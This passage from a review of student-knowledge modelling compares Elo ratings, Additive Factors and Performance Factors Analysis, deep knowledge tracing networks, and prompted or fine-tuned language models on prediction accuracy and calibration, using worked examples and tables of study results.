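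Elo ratings have a clear advantage over counting how many learners get an item right. If the software gives hard items to strong learners and easy items to weak ones, the items' success rates become more alike. In Pelánek's simulation of such a system, with 150 items, success rates gave poor estimates of difficulty however many learners took part. Elo ratings did nearly as well as a much slower standard method. He says good estimates of difficulty need at least about 100 learners. After that, ten answers from a new learner gave ability estimates that correlated at 0.8 with the true values.

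Outline Maps, a geography program with more than 100,000 users, estimates the chance that a learner can already find Chile from the learner's general geography ability and Chile's difficulty. After the first question about Chile, it updates the estimate using different constants for right and wrong answers, because a learner who gets the question wrong still sees the answer. It also adds a temporary bonus to account for short-term memory. The bonus is 80 divided by the number of seconds since the last attempt, so it is 2 points after 40 seconds and 0.1 after 800.

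Math Garden, an arithmetic program, includes speed in its score. Fast right answers raise the score most, and fast wrong answers lower it most. Ana's nine-second mistake would count heavily against her under this rule. Pelánek thinks the rule suits programs that show learners the clock. Elo ratings have no statistical guarantees, so he recommends them for practice and low-stakes tests.

### Counting practice

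An Elo rating goes up when a learner does better than predicted, but the formula contains nothing about practice. The Additive Factors Model adds it explicitly. For each skill *k* that an item needs, the model has an easiness β and a learning rate γ, and it counts the learner's earlier opportunities to practise the skill, T:

P(right) = σ(ability + Σ(β_k + γ_k T_k))

With an ability of 0.2, an easiness of −0.5 and a learning rate of 0.1, six practice opportunities raise the predicted probability of a correct answer from 0.43 to 0.57. The increase is the same regardless of how many of the six attempts were correct.

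Because each term has a plain meaning, researchers often use the model for analysis. *KCluster* (2025) uses it to compare software-generated lists of skills by how well the model predicts students' answers with each list. *From Heuristics to Analytics* (2026) refits the model over a rolling five-week window to forecast students' engagement.

*Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate* (2026) reports that researchers applied a version with a separate learning rate for each learner to 27 datasets and found that learners differed substantially in initial knowledge but little in how fast they learned. Abdelrahman and colleagues report that individual learning rates improve Bayesian knowledge tracing more than individual starting points do. These findings seem to conflict, but both could be right because the two models define learning rate differently. In the first, it is the gain in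 log-odds per practice opportunity, while in Bayesian knowledge tracing it is the chance of switching from not knowing to knowing.

Pavlik, Cen and Koedinger (2009), in *Performance factors analysis*, wanted a model that could handle items needing several skills and still follow individual students. Their model, known as PFA, replaces the single practice count with separate counts of earlier successes (*s*) and failures (*f*) on each skill:

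P(right) = σ(Σ(β_k + γ_k s_k + ρ_k f_k))

Ana has three right answers and three wrong ones. With invented weights of −0.5 for easiness, 0.4 for each right answer and −0.1 for each wrong one, her total is −0.5 + 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.4, and her predicted chance of answering correctly is 0.60. Ben has three right answers and no wrong ones, so his total is 0.7 and his predicted chance is 0.67.

The failure weight combines two opposite effects. A mistake is evidence that the learner is struggling, but also a chance to learn from the correction. If the second effect were stronger and the fitted weight were +0.1, Ana's prediction would be 0.73, higher than Ben's, even though he has made no mistakes.

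PFA also ignores the order of answers. Ana would still get 0.60 if her three right answers had all come first and her three wrong ones last. Bayesian knowledge tracing, with the parameters from Ben's example, gives her a mastery probability of 0.78 after her actual answers but would give 0.22 after the reordered ones. Later versions of PFA account for order by giving recent answers more weight.

Adding up skill scores also has a drawback, because strength in one skill can offset weakness in another. If a problem requires two skills and a learner scores 2 on one and −2 on the other, the total is 0 and the model predicts a 0.50 probability of a correct answer, although a learner who lacks a necessary skill will usually fail.

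| Model | Difficulty of each item | Separate weights for success and failure | Learning with practice | Order of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rasch, two-parameter | Yes | No | No | No |
| Elo | Yes | In some versions | Only as a moving rating | Yes |
| Additive Factors Model | Only of each skill | No | Yes | No |
| PFA | Only of each skill | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bayesian knowledge tracing | Not in the standard version | Through slip and guess | Yes | Yes |

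None of the logistic models estimates the probability that a learner has mastered a skill. According to the lecture on PFA in the University of Pennsylvania's *Knowledge Inference*, PFA expresses skill only as the probability that the learner's next answer will be correct. A tutor that uses PFA must therefore base its mastery threshold on that prediction.

### Logistic models against neural networks

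*Deep Knowledge Tracing* (2015) introduced DKT, a neural network that processes a learner's answers in order, and reported an AUC 25% higher than that of Bayesian knowledge tracing. Other researchers then found that duplicated rows in an ASSISTments file had inflated the gain. *When is Deep Learning the Best Approach to Knowledge Tracing?* (Gervet, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) made a broader comparison on nine datasets, always testing models on learners whose answers were not in the training data.

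Their best logistic model combined the Rasch terms, PFA's counts, and each learner's total successes and failures across all skills. It used the logarithm of one plus each count, so a first success adds about eight times as much as an eleventh.

| Dataset | Median learners per item | Best logistic AUC | DKT AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra I 2005–06 | 1 | **0.831** | 0.821 |
| Bridge to Algebra 2006–07 | 4 | **0.803** | 0.790 |
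| ASSISTments 2009–10 | 10 | **0.772** | 0.757 |
| Spanish exercises | 178 | **0.863** | 0.832 |
| ASSISTments 2012–13 | 22 | 0.751 | **0.771** |
| ASSISTments 2017 | 90 | 0.714 | **0.770** |
| Engineering statics | 136 | 0.819 | **0.829** |
| Squirrel AI mathematics | 137 | 0.765 | **0.772** |
| ASSISTments 2015 | – | 0.702 | **0.731** |

The network tended to do better when many learners had tried each item. With few learners per item, it overfitted to chance patterns in the training data. When Gervet and colleagues trained both models on smaller samples of the Squirrel data, the logistic model did better until the sample reached about a million answers. The Spanish data were an exception because the typical learner had given nearly 3,000 answers. The network stopped improving after about 1,000 answers from a learner, while the logistic model's counts kept adding useful information.

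The network also benefited from using the order of a learner's past answers. When Gervet and colleagues trained a separate network for each skill, it still beat the logistic model on the ASSISTments 2017 and statics data, so information from other skills can't explain its lead there. Part of the large gap on ASSISTments 2017 came from repeated attempts at the same item, since the gap shrank from 0.056 to 0.016 when only first attempts were counted.

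Performance depended more on how a logistic model was built than on whether the model was logistic. On the Squirrel data, plain PFA had an AUC of 0.614, while the best logistic model had 0.765. *Assessing the Performance of Online Students* later added features such as the pattern of a learner's latest answers and which videos the learner had watched, and combined models that specialized in different parts of a course. The resulting method had an average AUC of 0.808 on four large datasets, compared with 0.767 for the previous best logistic method, and also beat the neural networks in the comparison.

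Choosing such features by hand is slow, so Pavlik and Eglington automated the choice in *Automated Search Improves Logistic Knowledge Tracing*. One of their methods starts with an empty model and repeatedly adds the feature that most improves the fit, after a penalty for extra parameters. They tested it on data from 478 adults who filled in missing words in sentences about statistics. In one run, adding a count of past successes on the missing word raised the AUC from 0.50 to 0.75. Adding the time since the learner last saw the same item raised it to 0.79, adding item difficulty raised it to 0.84, and adding the learner's recent success rate raised it to 0.86. Their other method starts with all the features and penalizes large weights until most of them fall to zero.

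On the statistics sentences, the best model found by the search averaged 0.859 and DKT averaged 0.752. Much of the difference probably came from forgetting. Learners' success rate fell from about 80% within 30 seconds of the last practice to about 45% after ten minutes, but DKT didn't receive the practice times and predicted roughly 60% throughout.

The other two results are weaker evidence for logistic models. On MATHia data from 500 students, the scores were 0.829 and 0.825, practically a tie. On ASSISTments 2012–13, they were 0.788 and 0.773, but the logistic model relied heavily on ten levels of problem difficulty. Pavlik and Eglington describe calculating those levels from held-out answers. If the model then had to predict those same answers, the comparison unfairly favoured it.

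Two comparisons from 2026 gave the competing models the same information. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (Padi, Morampudi and colleagues, 2026) used a model made of many small decision trees instead of a logistic one. With 13 features, including response times and item difficulty, its AUC was 0.777 on ASSISTments 2012 and 0.786 on a cleaned version of the 2009 data. With only the features that could be derived from skill labels and right-or-wrong marks, it scored 0.697 and 0.717, while the neural networks scored 0.700 and 0.720. The networks had standard settings and might have done better with tuning, but most of the trees' lead clearly came from the extra information.

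Saputra (2026), in *When Knowledge-Tracing Rankings Depend on Available History*, compared three models using only each learner's last 20 answers in ASSISTments 2015. The measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the prediction and the result, so lower is better. A logistic model that used only counts scored 0.1767, and a small neural network scored 0.1751. The logistic model improved to 0.1739 when it was also given a few facts about order, such as whether the last answer was right and how long ago the learner last practised the skill. The network's lead over simpler logistic models therefore came partly from information about order that those models lacked. The final difference of 0.0012 is tiny, though, and comes from a single split of the data and one training run of the network.

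Average scores can also hide where a model fails. Zhang, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *A Case Study Reexamining the Cold-Start Problem in Knowledge Tracing Models*, followed learners through their first eight attempts at each of four skills in the newest ASSISTments data:

| Attempt at the skill | PFA AUC | Bayesian knowledge tracing AUC | DKT AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.498 | 0.482 | 0.635 |
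| 2nd | 0.657 | 0.659 | 0.698 |
| 8th | 0.737 | 0.741 | 0.760 |

At a learner's first attempt at a skill, PFA's counts are all zero, so it makes the same prediction for everyone and does no better than chance. DKT can already use the learner's answers on other skills. So can a logistic model with total counts across skills, like the one Gervet and colleagues built, but on the Squirrel data it needed about 60 answers from a new learner to get close to its best accuracy, while DKT needed about ten.

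## Neural networks and language models as predictors

DKT can predict how a learner will do on a skill she has never tried because it keeps one list of numbers, called the hidden state, for all skills. An answer on any skill can change the whole list. Training adjusts the network to predict earlier learners' answers as well as it can, without a developer deciding what the numbers stand for.

### What enters and leaves Deep Knowledge Tracing

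After each answer, the network receives a code that identifies the skill and whether the answer was right, so 50 skills require 100 codes. The standard version receives no other information, such as the question's wording, the response time or the use of hints. For each of the 50 skills, it then predicts the probability that the learner would answer correctly if that skill came next. *Back to the basics* (Wilson, Karklin and colleagues, 2016) describes a version whose codes identify the item instead of the skill, which needs no list of skills but a much larger network. Abdelrahman and colleagues list variants that add inputs such as time spent, question text or the links between skills.

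In the simplest version, two formulas connect the input to the output:

h_t = tanh(W_x x_t + W_h h_(t−1) + b)

p_t = σ(W_y h_t + c)

Here x_t is the code for the latest answer, h_(t−1) is the hidden state before that answer, and p_t is the list of predictions. The three Ws are tables of weights, and b and c are constants. The tanh function converts any number to one between −1 and 1. The network is called "recurrent" because it uses each hidden state as an input to the next step.

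Take an invented network whose hidden state is a single number, starting at 0. At each step it keeps 0.8 of the old number, adds 1 for a right answer on two-step equations or subtracts 1 for a wrong one, and applies tanh. It predicts σ(1.5h + 0.3) for two-step equations and σ(0.9h + 1) for one-step equations. Ana's first three answers would change its predictions like this:

| Ana's answer | Hidden state | Prediction, two-step equations | Prediction, one-step equations |
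|---|---|---|---|
| (Start) | 0 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Wrong | −0.76 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| Wrong | −0.92 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| Right | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.77 |

The prediction for one-step equations changes even though Ana hasn't answered any. That makes sense for two skills this closely related, but the formulas don't limit the effect to related skills.

The original network had 200 long short-term memory (LSTM) hidden units, each of which holds its value until the input triggers a change. *How Deep is Knowledge Tracing?* (Khajah, Lindsey and Mozer, 2016) puts the network's size at about 250,000 parameters for 50 skills, whereas Bayesian knowledge tracing needs 200 parameters.

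Training minimizes log loss, but at each step it checks only one of the 50 predictions, the one for the skill the learner practised next. It checks predictions for the other 49 skills only when the learner practises them.

None of the 50 numbers is a mastery probability. *Extending Deep Knowledge Tracing* (2019) points out that when DKT is run on single items, it doesn't even give a general prediction for a skill. To get one, the researchers averaged each learner's predictions over the items the learner had answered on that skill. The hidden state is no substitute because, as Liu and colleagues note, it is hard to tell how its numbers relate to what the learner knows.

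### Memory networks and attention

The Dynamic Key-Value Memory Network (DKVMN, 2017) divides the learner's record into slots. Each slot has a fixed key, which represents a concept, and a changing value, which represents the learner's state on that concept. When an item comes up, the network compares it with all the keys and turns the matches into weights, perhaps 0.7 for one slot, 0.2 for another and very little for the rest. It uses these weights to combine the values into a prediction and, after the learner answers, to update them. An answer about fractions should barely change a slot for geometry. According to *On the Interpretability of Deep Learning Based Models for Knowledge Tracing* (2021), the network learns these hidden skills automatically. The skills have no names, so a teacher couldn't identify them from a report.

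Self-Attentive Knowledge Tracing (SAKT), from 2019, has no running record to update. For each prediction it goes back to the learner's earlier answers and weights them by their relevance to the next item:

weight_i = exp(q·k_i / √d) / Σ_j exp(q·k_j / √d)

summary = Σ_i weight_i v_i

The list of numbers q represents the next item, and the lists k_i and v_i represent earlier answer *i*. The product q·k_i multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds up the results, so it is large when the two lists are similar. The lists have length d, and dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing too large. Further layers turn the summary into a probability.

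Suppose Ana's next item is a two-step equation. Her three earlier answers were on a two-step equation, a map question and a one-step equation, and their relevance scores are 2, 0 and 1. The weights are then 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24, so her answer to the map question has little effect on the prediction.

Attentive Knowledge Tracing (AKT), from 2020, adds a decay that shrinks the scores of older answers. If the decay cut Ana's first score from 2 to 1 and left the others unchanged, the two equations would each get a weight of 0.42. AKT also represents each item by its skill plus an adjustment for the item's difficulty, an idea from the Rasch model.

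These designs seem better suited to the problem than a single hidden state, but they predicted little or no better in several direct comparisons, including the Khan Academy test below.

### How the early lead shrank

*Deep Knowledge Tracing* reported an AUC of 0.86 on the 2009–2010 ASSISTments data. The best earlier figure for Bayesian knowledge tracing was 0.69, hence the widely quoted 25% gain. The result drew press enquiries, but within months two groups of critics had found that much of the gain came from factors other than the network.

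Wilson and colleagues, most of whom worked at the education company Knewton, found that duplicate rows in the ASSISTments data inflated the measured accuracy of neural networks. A problem that involves two skills fills two rows in the file, both with the same result. A network that processes all of a learner's answers in one sequence can learn which skills appear together and copy the first row's result to predict the second. About a quarter of the rows were duplicates of this kind. A model that predicted 75% of genuine answers correctly and every duplicate would appear to be 81% accurate.

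Bayesian knowledge tracing gained nothing from the duplicate rows, because it puts each skill's rows in a separate sequence. Wilson and colleagues reproduced the 0.86 with their own network when they left the duplicates in. After they removed the duplicates, the network no longer beat the simple models.

Answers can leak into a test in other ways. ASSISTments marks an item wrong if the learner asks for a hint, so a model given the number of hints on the current item almost has the answer. Worden and colleagues withheld the hint count for the item being predicted. Splitting one learner's answers at random between training and testing also leaks answers, because the model can train on her later answers and then be tested on her earlier ones. Testing only on learners whose answers were all left out of the training data prevents this.

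Wilson and colleagues also compared the network with Rasch-type models on three datasets, and the simpler models matched or beat it on all three. The best one grouped items made from the same template, so it could use similar items to help estimate the difficulty of an item with few answers. The comparison wasn't quite even, because the network was too slow to train on individual items in the two larger datasets and used coarser labels than the other models.

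*Deep Knowledge Tracing* reported an AUC of 0.67 for Bayesian knowledge tracing, but Khajah and colleagues got 0.73 from the same model. The difference probably comes from how the AUC was calculated. It can be calculated from all the predictions pooled together, or for each skill and then averaged. Averaging gives lower scores because a model gets no credit for predicting that some skills are harder than others. The original paper seems to have pooled the predictions for its neural network but averaged across skills for Bayesian knowledge tracing.

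Adding forgetting then raised Bayesian knowledge tracing to 0.83. The scoring method accounted for about a third of the original gap of 0.19, and forgetting for about half. The forgetting parameter probably helped because it makes the estimate follow recent answers more closely, which can improve predictions even if learners forget nothing. Even a simple weighted average of past results, with each answer's weight halving about every five steps, fitted the ASSISTments data better than the classic model.

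Khajah and colleagues added two more features to Bayesian knowledge tracing: a general ability for each learner and an automatic regrouping of items into skills. The extended model beat DKT by 0.05 on simulated learners and 0.01 on Spanish exercises, and lost by 0.03 on ASSISTments and 0.01 on engineering statics. They concluded that DKT's strength was its flexibility in picking up simple patterns, such as streaks and differences in ability, and that it hadn't captured anything deeper about learning. They also credited DKT with finding those patterns unaided, whereas they had needed expertise and a separate change to Bayesian knowledge tracing for each one.

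A later replication, *Empirical Evaluation of Deep Learning Models for Knowledge Tracing*, tested versions of DKT, DKVMN and SAKT against simpler models. The networks generally did better, but not always, and not necessarily by much. Very crude baselines sometimes beat them on accuracy, the share of answers predicted correctly. This can happen because even a useless model can have high accuracy. If learners get 80% of items right, for example, predicting "right" every time is 80% accurate.

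Research habits have changed slowly since then. *A Systematic Review of Deep Knowledge Tracing (2015-2025)* (2025) covers 84 studies, of which 82% used ASSISTments data and 90% relied mainly on the AUC. Only three measured whether estimates of a learner's knowledge stayed stable from one answer to the next.

### Khan Academy's evaluation for real use

In *Practical Evaluation of Deep Knowledge Tracing Models for use in Learning Platforms* (2025), Yamkovenko, Hogg and colleagues at Khan Academy examined whether such networks were fit to run on a learning platform. They trained an LSTM version of DKT and a SAKT model on 114 million answers from 563,954 learners in a sixth-grade mathematics course. The researchers excluded learners who got more than 90% right because typical users mattered most to them.

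On 140,989 other learners, both networks had an AUC of 0.81. At a cutoff of 0.5, SAKT correctly predicted 89% of the right answers but only 49% of the wrong ones. The LSTM's figures were 90% and 48%. Since learners got 71% of items right, SAKT's results for 1,000 answers would look like this:

| | Actually right | Actually wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicted right** | 632 | 148 |
| **Predicted wrong** | 78 | 142 |

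A tutor that offered help only when SAKT predicted a mistake would miss 148 of the 290 mistakes, and about a third of its 220 offers would go to learners who were about to answer correctly.

The cutoff is part of the problem. If a model predicts 0.60 and the learner gets the item wrong, the table shows a miss, although the model gave that outcome a 40% chance. A higher cutoff would catch more mistakes but raise more false alarms. The predictions were also weak, spread almost evenly between 0 and 1 for items that learners went on to get wrong.

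Yamkovenko and colleagues tried training on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, adding layers to the network and adding the question text, but none of these changes solved the problem. The networks did worst with learners who made isolated mistakes between right answers, and better with learners who made several mistakes in a row (the correlation was −0.78). Many isolated mistakes may be slips, and no model could predict from past answers when Ana will mistype.

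The researchers also compared the networks with a Rasch-type model that gives each learner one fixed ability. They used learners with at least 200 answers and scored predictions only for the last quarter of each sequence. The LSTM had an AUC of 0.79, SAKT 0.77 and the Rasch-type model 0.74. The networks' lead is modest, considering that the Rasch-type model cannot represent learning.

Three more obstacles appeared when the team tested the networks on 2,773 learners from school districts that pay for the platform:

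- **New learners.** Predictions improved quickly over the first 10 to 20 answers and then levelled off. A platform would need some other method until then.
- **Stray answers.** The team reversed a learner's latest result, as if she had clicked the wrong button, and measured how far the next prediction moved. Early in a sequence it moved a lot. After about 50 answers the typical change was still 0.06 to 0.10.
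- **Question order.** Two invented learners each answered seven questions on ratios, all correctly, and seven on negative numbers, all wrongly. One did the ratios first and the other did them last. By the end, SAKT's predictions for ratios differed by more than 0.10. When the team repeated this with all pairs of 38 exercises, the average difference was 0.28.

The order effect is the most serious of these for a teacher. Recent answers should count for more, but seven mistakes on negative numbers are weak evidence that a learner no longer understands ratios. SAKT showed the same effect as the LSTM, although some researchers had hoped that attention would fix the problem by letting the model draw directly on the relevant earlier answers.

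A likely cause is the training method, which checks only the prediction for the next item. The network can do well by following the learner's current streak, and it is not immediately penalized for lowering its predictions on everything else. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022) had already observed in *Modifying Deep Knowledge Tracing for Multi-step Problems* that DKT predicts recorded answers accurately but often gives inconsistent predictions for skills when a tutor uses it live. They changed the training to check more of the predictions at each step, which made the predictions steadier.

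Yamkovenko and colleagues advise against using either network for high-stakes decisions. They find it acceptable for a network to decide when a learner moves on in a fixed course, provided she must answer a minimum number of questions on every skill. They are more worried about displaying estimates for all her skills at once, because one bad run of answers could lower every estimate.

### Prompted language models

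A language model such as GPT or Llama learns from a vast amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. To use one for knowledge tracing, a developer writes out a learner's history and asks the model whether the learner's next answer will be right. The developer can prompt the model without changing it, or fine-tune it by continuing its training on learners' answers.

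Worden and colleagues prompted four models with histories from FoundationalASSIST, including the full questions and what the learners had written. The models made about 27,700 predictions for 500 learners. Always predicting "right" would have been 51.3% accurate.

| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 56.2% | 0.559 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking | 55.8% | 0.555 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-Instruct | 54.0% | 0.539 |
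| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 52.3% | 0.512 |

The models' scores were about as low with 400 earlier answers as with 50. The models also tended to overestimate learners. Llama did this most, predicting only 13% of the wrong answers. When learners wrote something wrong, even the best model predicted what they had written less than 14% of the time.

But the test was unusually hard. Worden and colleagues took the first right answer and the first wrong one, where both existed, from each run of ten problems. Strong and weak learners therefore contributed similar mixtures of right and wrong answers, and knowing that a learner was strong did little to help predict their answers. DKT would probably have scored lower than usual here too, but the published results don't include any specialized models.

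*Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate* (Bhattacharyya, Mitton and colleagues, 2026), a study run by Eedi, directly compared models on 64,000 answers from 1,600 learners. The costs are for 100,000 learners with 40 predictions each per year.

| Model | Accuracy | Seconds per learner | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eedi's own small network | 72.8% | Under 0.25 | Under $2 |
| SAKT | 72.7% | Under 0.25 | Under $2 |
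| DKT | 71.8% | Under 0.25 | Under $2 |
| Llama-1B, fine-tuned | 71.0% | 1,599 | $11,991 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 66.5% | 128 | $1,230 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 64.6% | 3,299 | $24,741 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.6% | 3.1 | $2,322 |
| Llama-1B, prompted | 33.5% | 1,599 | $11,991 |

Always predicting "right" would have scored 66.5%, so no prompted model beat it. (Eedi calls its own network LLM KT, but it isn't a language model, and it has no connection with LLMKT, which predicts answers within a tutoring dialogue.)

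The prompted Llama-1B often failed to give a yes or no, and its 33.5% is exactly what a model would score by predicting "wrong" every time. That score reflects a failure to follow instructions more than poor judgement of learners. Eedi ran the Llama and Qwen models one prediction at a time on an ordinary processor with no graphics chip, and their costs follow directly from the very long running times. The prices for Gemini and GPT-4o-mini are a better guide, at one or two cents per learner per year. That is hundreds of times the cost of DKT, but few schools would notice it, so the low accuracy is a stronger objection than the cost.

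Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Problems with Large Language Models for Learner Modelling*, report a similar gap on ASSISTments data, where a prompted Llama 3 8B had an AUC of 0.69 and DKT had 0.83. The language model received the names of the skills but only numbers for the questions, so it couldn't judge a question's difficulty from its wording. The paper also cites work by Li and others in which prompted GPT-4 and GLM-4 matched specialized networks when given detailed text.

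Most of the models named are small or built to be cheap, and none was among the strongest available by late 2026, so these results don't show how well a leading model would predict learners' answers.

### Fine-tuned language models

All three studies that tried fine-tuning used LoRA, which freezes the original model and trains a small set of added weights. Fine-tuning improved the models in all three, but they outperformed DKT in only one.

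Hooshyar and colleagues also checked whether each model's estimate for a skill moved the right way, up after a right answer and down after a wrong one:

| Model | AUC | Updates in the wrong direction | Average change between attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DKT | 0.83 | 41% | 0.11 |
| Llama 3 8B, prompted | 0.69 | 50% | 0.12 |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 0.77 | 45% | 0.29 |

The prompted model did no better than chance at moving its estimates in the right direction. Fine-tuning made the direction right slightly more often, but it also made the estimates jump about. In one learner's record, the fine-tuned model's estimate for multiplying and dividing integers fell to 50% after a right answer, then rose to 85% after another.

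DKT's estimates moved the wrong way 41% of the time, so Hooshyar and colleagues are generous in describing its updates as stable and coherent. Some of those moves may be harmless, since answers on other skills can shift an estimate between two attempts. Even so, a learner who watched her score would often see it fall after a right answer. DKT's clearest advantage in this study was that it needed much less computing to train. It trained in 51 seconds on a modest graphics chip, while fine-tuning Llama took 198 hours on two high-end ones.

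In *Next Token Knowledge Tracing*, Norris, Gal and Bulathwela (2025) got far better results by giving the language model each question's text and answer options. They fine-tuned two Llama 3.2 models on learner histories from Eedi, training them to predict only the words "Correct" and "Incorrect". The data contained 1.9 million answers from 39,873 learners, and they kept a tenth of the learners for testing.

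| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuned | 0.903 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned | 0.891 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, prompted | 0.756 |
| DKT | 0.732 |
| AKT | 0.724 |
| AKT with question text | 0.722 |

Most of the improvement came from the text. With only question numbers, the larger model had an AUC of 0.771, about the same as Hooshyar and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama, which also lacked the question text. Adding concept names raised the AUC to 0.846, and the full text raised it to 0.903.

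Giving the same text to AKT, a small network, did not improve its predictions. Adding question text had also failed to improve Khan Academy's prediction of mistakes, and Eedi's network, which uses text, beat SAKT by only 0.1 percentage points. All three attempts condense each question into a fixed list of numbers before the network receives it. Fine-tuning lets the language model adjust how it processes the wording, which may be why it gained so much more.

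Text is especially useful for a new question, which has no past answers from which to estimate its difficulty. Norris and colleagues held back ten questions from training. Their models had an F1 score of 0.843 on both the familiar questions and the new ones, while the older networks' score fell from 0.777 on familiar questions to 0.732 on new ones. F1 combines the share of right answers that a model predicts with the share of its "right" predictions that are correct.

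The two Eedi studies are hard to reconcile. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also gave their fine-tuned Llama-1B the question text, yet it finished slightly behind DKT, while the 1B model that Norris and colleagues trained was six percentage points more accurate than their DKT. The studies used different samples of Eedi data and different training methods. DKT's accuracy in the Norris study was also suspiciously low at 63.2%, when predicting that every answer was right would have scored 62.3%. In Bhattacharyya and colleagues' test, DKT beat the equivalent baseline by five points. A weak DKT would make the language model look better by comparison, but it can't explain an AUC of 0.90, which is far above the 0.81 that specialized networks reached at Khan Academy. However, the 0.90 comes from one mathematics platform and needs to be replicated on other data against well-tuned competitors.

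## Whether the stated probabilities come true

Tutoring software often compares a prediction with a cutoff, so a model with a high AUC can still end practice too soon if its predictions are inflated.

### Measuring calibration

To check calibration, researchers sort a model's predictions into bins, such as 0.7 to 0.8, and compare the average prediction in each bin with the share of answers that were right. A reliability curve plots that share on the vertical axis and the average prediction on the horizontal axis. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean the model overestimates learners, and points above it mean the reverse.

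The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the curve to one number:

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / N) × |r_m − p_m|

Here bin *m* contains n_m of the N answers, r_m is the share of them that were right, and p_m is their average prediction. The invented Model A gave ten learners predictions between 0.86 and 0.98, but only five answered correctly. With bins 0.1 wide, four predictions fall between 0.8 and 0.9. They average 0.875, and none of those learners answered correctly. The other six average 0.95, and five of those learners answered correctly. The ECE is 0.4 × 0.875 + 0.6 × 0.117 = 0.42. Model B's ECE is zero because learners with predictions of 0.80 and 0.20 answered correctly 80% and 20% of the time.

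A model can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) without being accurate, which *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) lists among the measure's best-known drawbacks. For example, predicting the base rate for everyone gives an ECE of zero. Errors can also cancel within a bin. Suppose a model predicts 0.75 for 100 answers to each of two items. If learners get 90% right on the first item and 60% on the second, 75% of the answers in the bin are correct, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE.

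The choice of bins also matters, especially when data are scarce. If a bin holds ten answers that each had a true 80% chance of being right, the share that are right typically differs from 0.80 by about 0.10 through luck alone. With millions of answers, this hardly matters. Padi and colleagues calculated the ECE of AKT on ASSISTments 2012 using bins of equal width and then bins with equal numbers of answers, and got 0.0236 both times.

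The Brier score and log loss need no bins. Both are proper scoring rules, which means that a model gets the best expected score only by predicting the true probability. Model A's Brier score is 0.39, worse than the 0.25 for predicting 0.50 every time. Model B is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.16, because a score of 0 requires a model to predict every answer correctly and with complete certainty. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) is therefore too strict in describing a Brier score of 0 as perfect calibration.

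Weather forecasters separate the two by splitting the Brier score into parts:

Brier score = calibration error − separation + base rate × (1 − base rate)

Calibration error is the average squared gap between the predictions in each bin and that bin's success rate. Separation is the average squared gap between each bin's success rate and the overall success rate. Model B has a calibration error of 0 and a separation of 0.09. The variance of the outcomes is 0.25, so Model B's Brier score is 0 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.16.

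*An Information-Theoretic Evaluation Framework for Benchmark and Model Diagnosis in Knowledge Tracing* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) similarly divides log loss into uncertainty that no model could remove and a penalty for predictions that differ from the true chance. If an answer has a true 80% chance of being right, a prediction of 0.80 has an expected log loss of 0.500 and a prediction of 0.90 has 0.545. The difference is the penalty. In real logs nobody knows the true chance, so researchers can only estimate how much of a model's log loss is avoidable.

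### How well calibrated student models are

Padi and colleagues' results on ASSISTments 2012 show how little AUC reveals about calibration:

| Model | AUC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees, 13 features | 0.777 | 0.0023 |
| Logistic regression, 13 features | 0.756 | 0.0133 |
| DKT | 0.700 | 0.0089 |
| Decision trees, skills and marks only | 0.697 | 0.0006 |
| AKT | 0.690 | 0.0236 |

The restricted trees and AKT have nearly the same AUC. AKT's calibration error is about 40 times as large, but it still averages only 2.4 percentage points. The test learners were new to the models but came from the same platform and period as the training learners, which makes this nearly the easiest test of calibration.

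The probabilities from Sun's model of engineering students also look accurate. Sun sorted the predictions into ten equal groups, and the reliability curve stayed within a few percentage points of the diagonal almost everywhere. The model slightly underestimated the chance of a correct answer when it predicted less than 20% and slightly overestimated it above 80%. The curves for samples of 20,000 and 40,000 answers were almost identical.

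But Sun doesn't mention keeping any answers back for testing, and a model can easily look calibrated on the answers used to fit it. The smaller sample has only about eight answers per learner, yet a quarter of the learners have ability estimates above 7.81, which means a predicted chance of a correct answer above 0.9999 on a skill of median difficulty. A learner who got all eight answers right fits that prediction, but would probably make a mistake eventually. The AUC also fell from about 0.83 to 0.80 when the sample doubled, as one would expect if the model was partly memorizing. The data also may not be what the paper calls them, because the skills named as easiest and hardest include congruence and percent discount, which are topics in school mathematics.

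Prompted language models can do much worse. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026) asked GPT-4.1 for the chance that a chemistry student would get the next step right. The data covered 630 steps by ten students, who were right about 36% of the time. Given only the student's last remark, GPT-4.1 predicted 69% on average. When the researchers added the problem, the student's earlier entries and the tutor's feedback, the average rose to 83%. The AUC improved slightly, from 0.53 to 0.57, while the overestimate grew from 33 to 47 percentage points. Asking for a plain yes or no reduced the overestimates to 6 and 20 points. The prompts gave no information about how often students succeed. GPT-4.1 was also no longer a leading model by 2026, but a smaller model made the same kind of error.

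### Rescaling the predictions

Developers can often correct such errors without retraining the model. They compare its predictions with learners' answers that were not used in training, then fit a function that adjusts each prediction.

Platt scaling works on the log-odds of the prediction, ln(p / (1 − p)), and fits two numbers:

new p = σ(a × log-odds + b)

Changing *a* spreads the predictions out or brings them closer together, and changing *b* raises or lowers them all. With *a* = 1 and *b* = −1, a prediction of 0.90 becomes 0.77 and one of 0.50 becomes 0.27.

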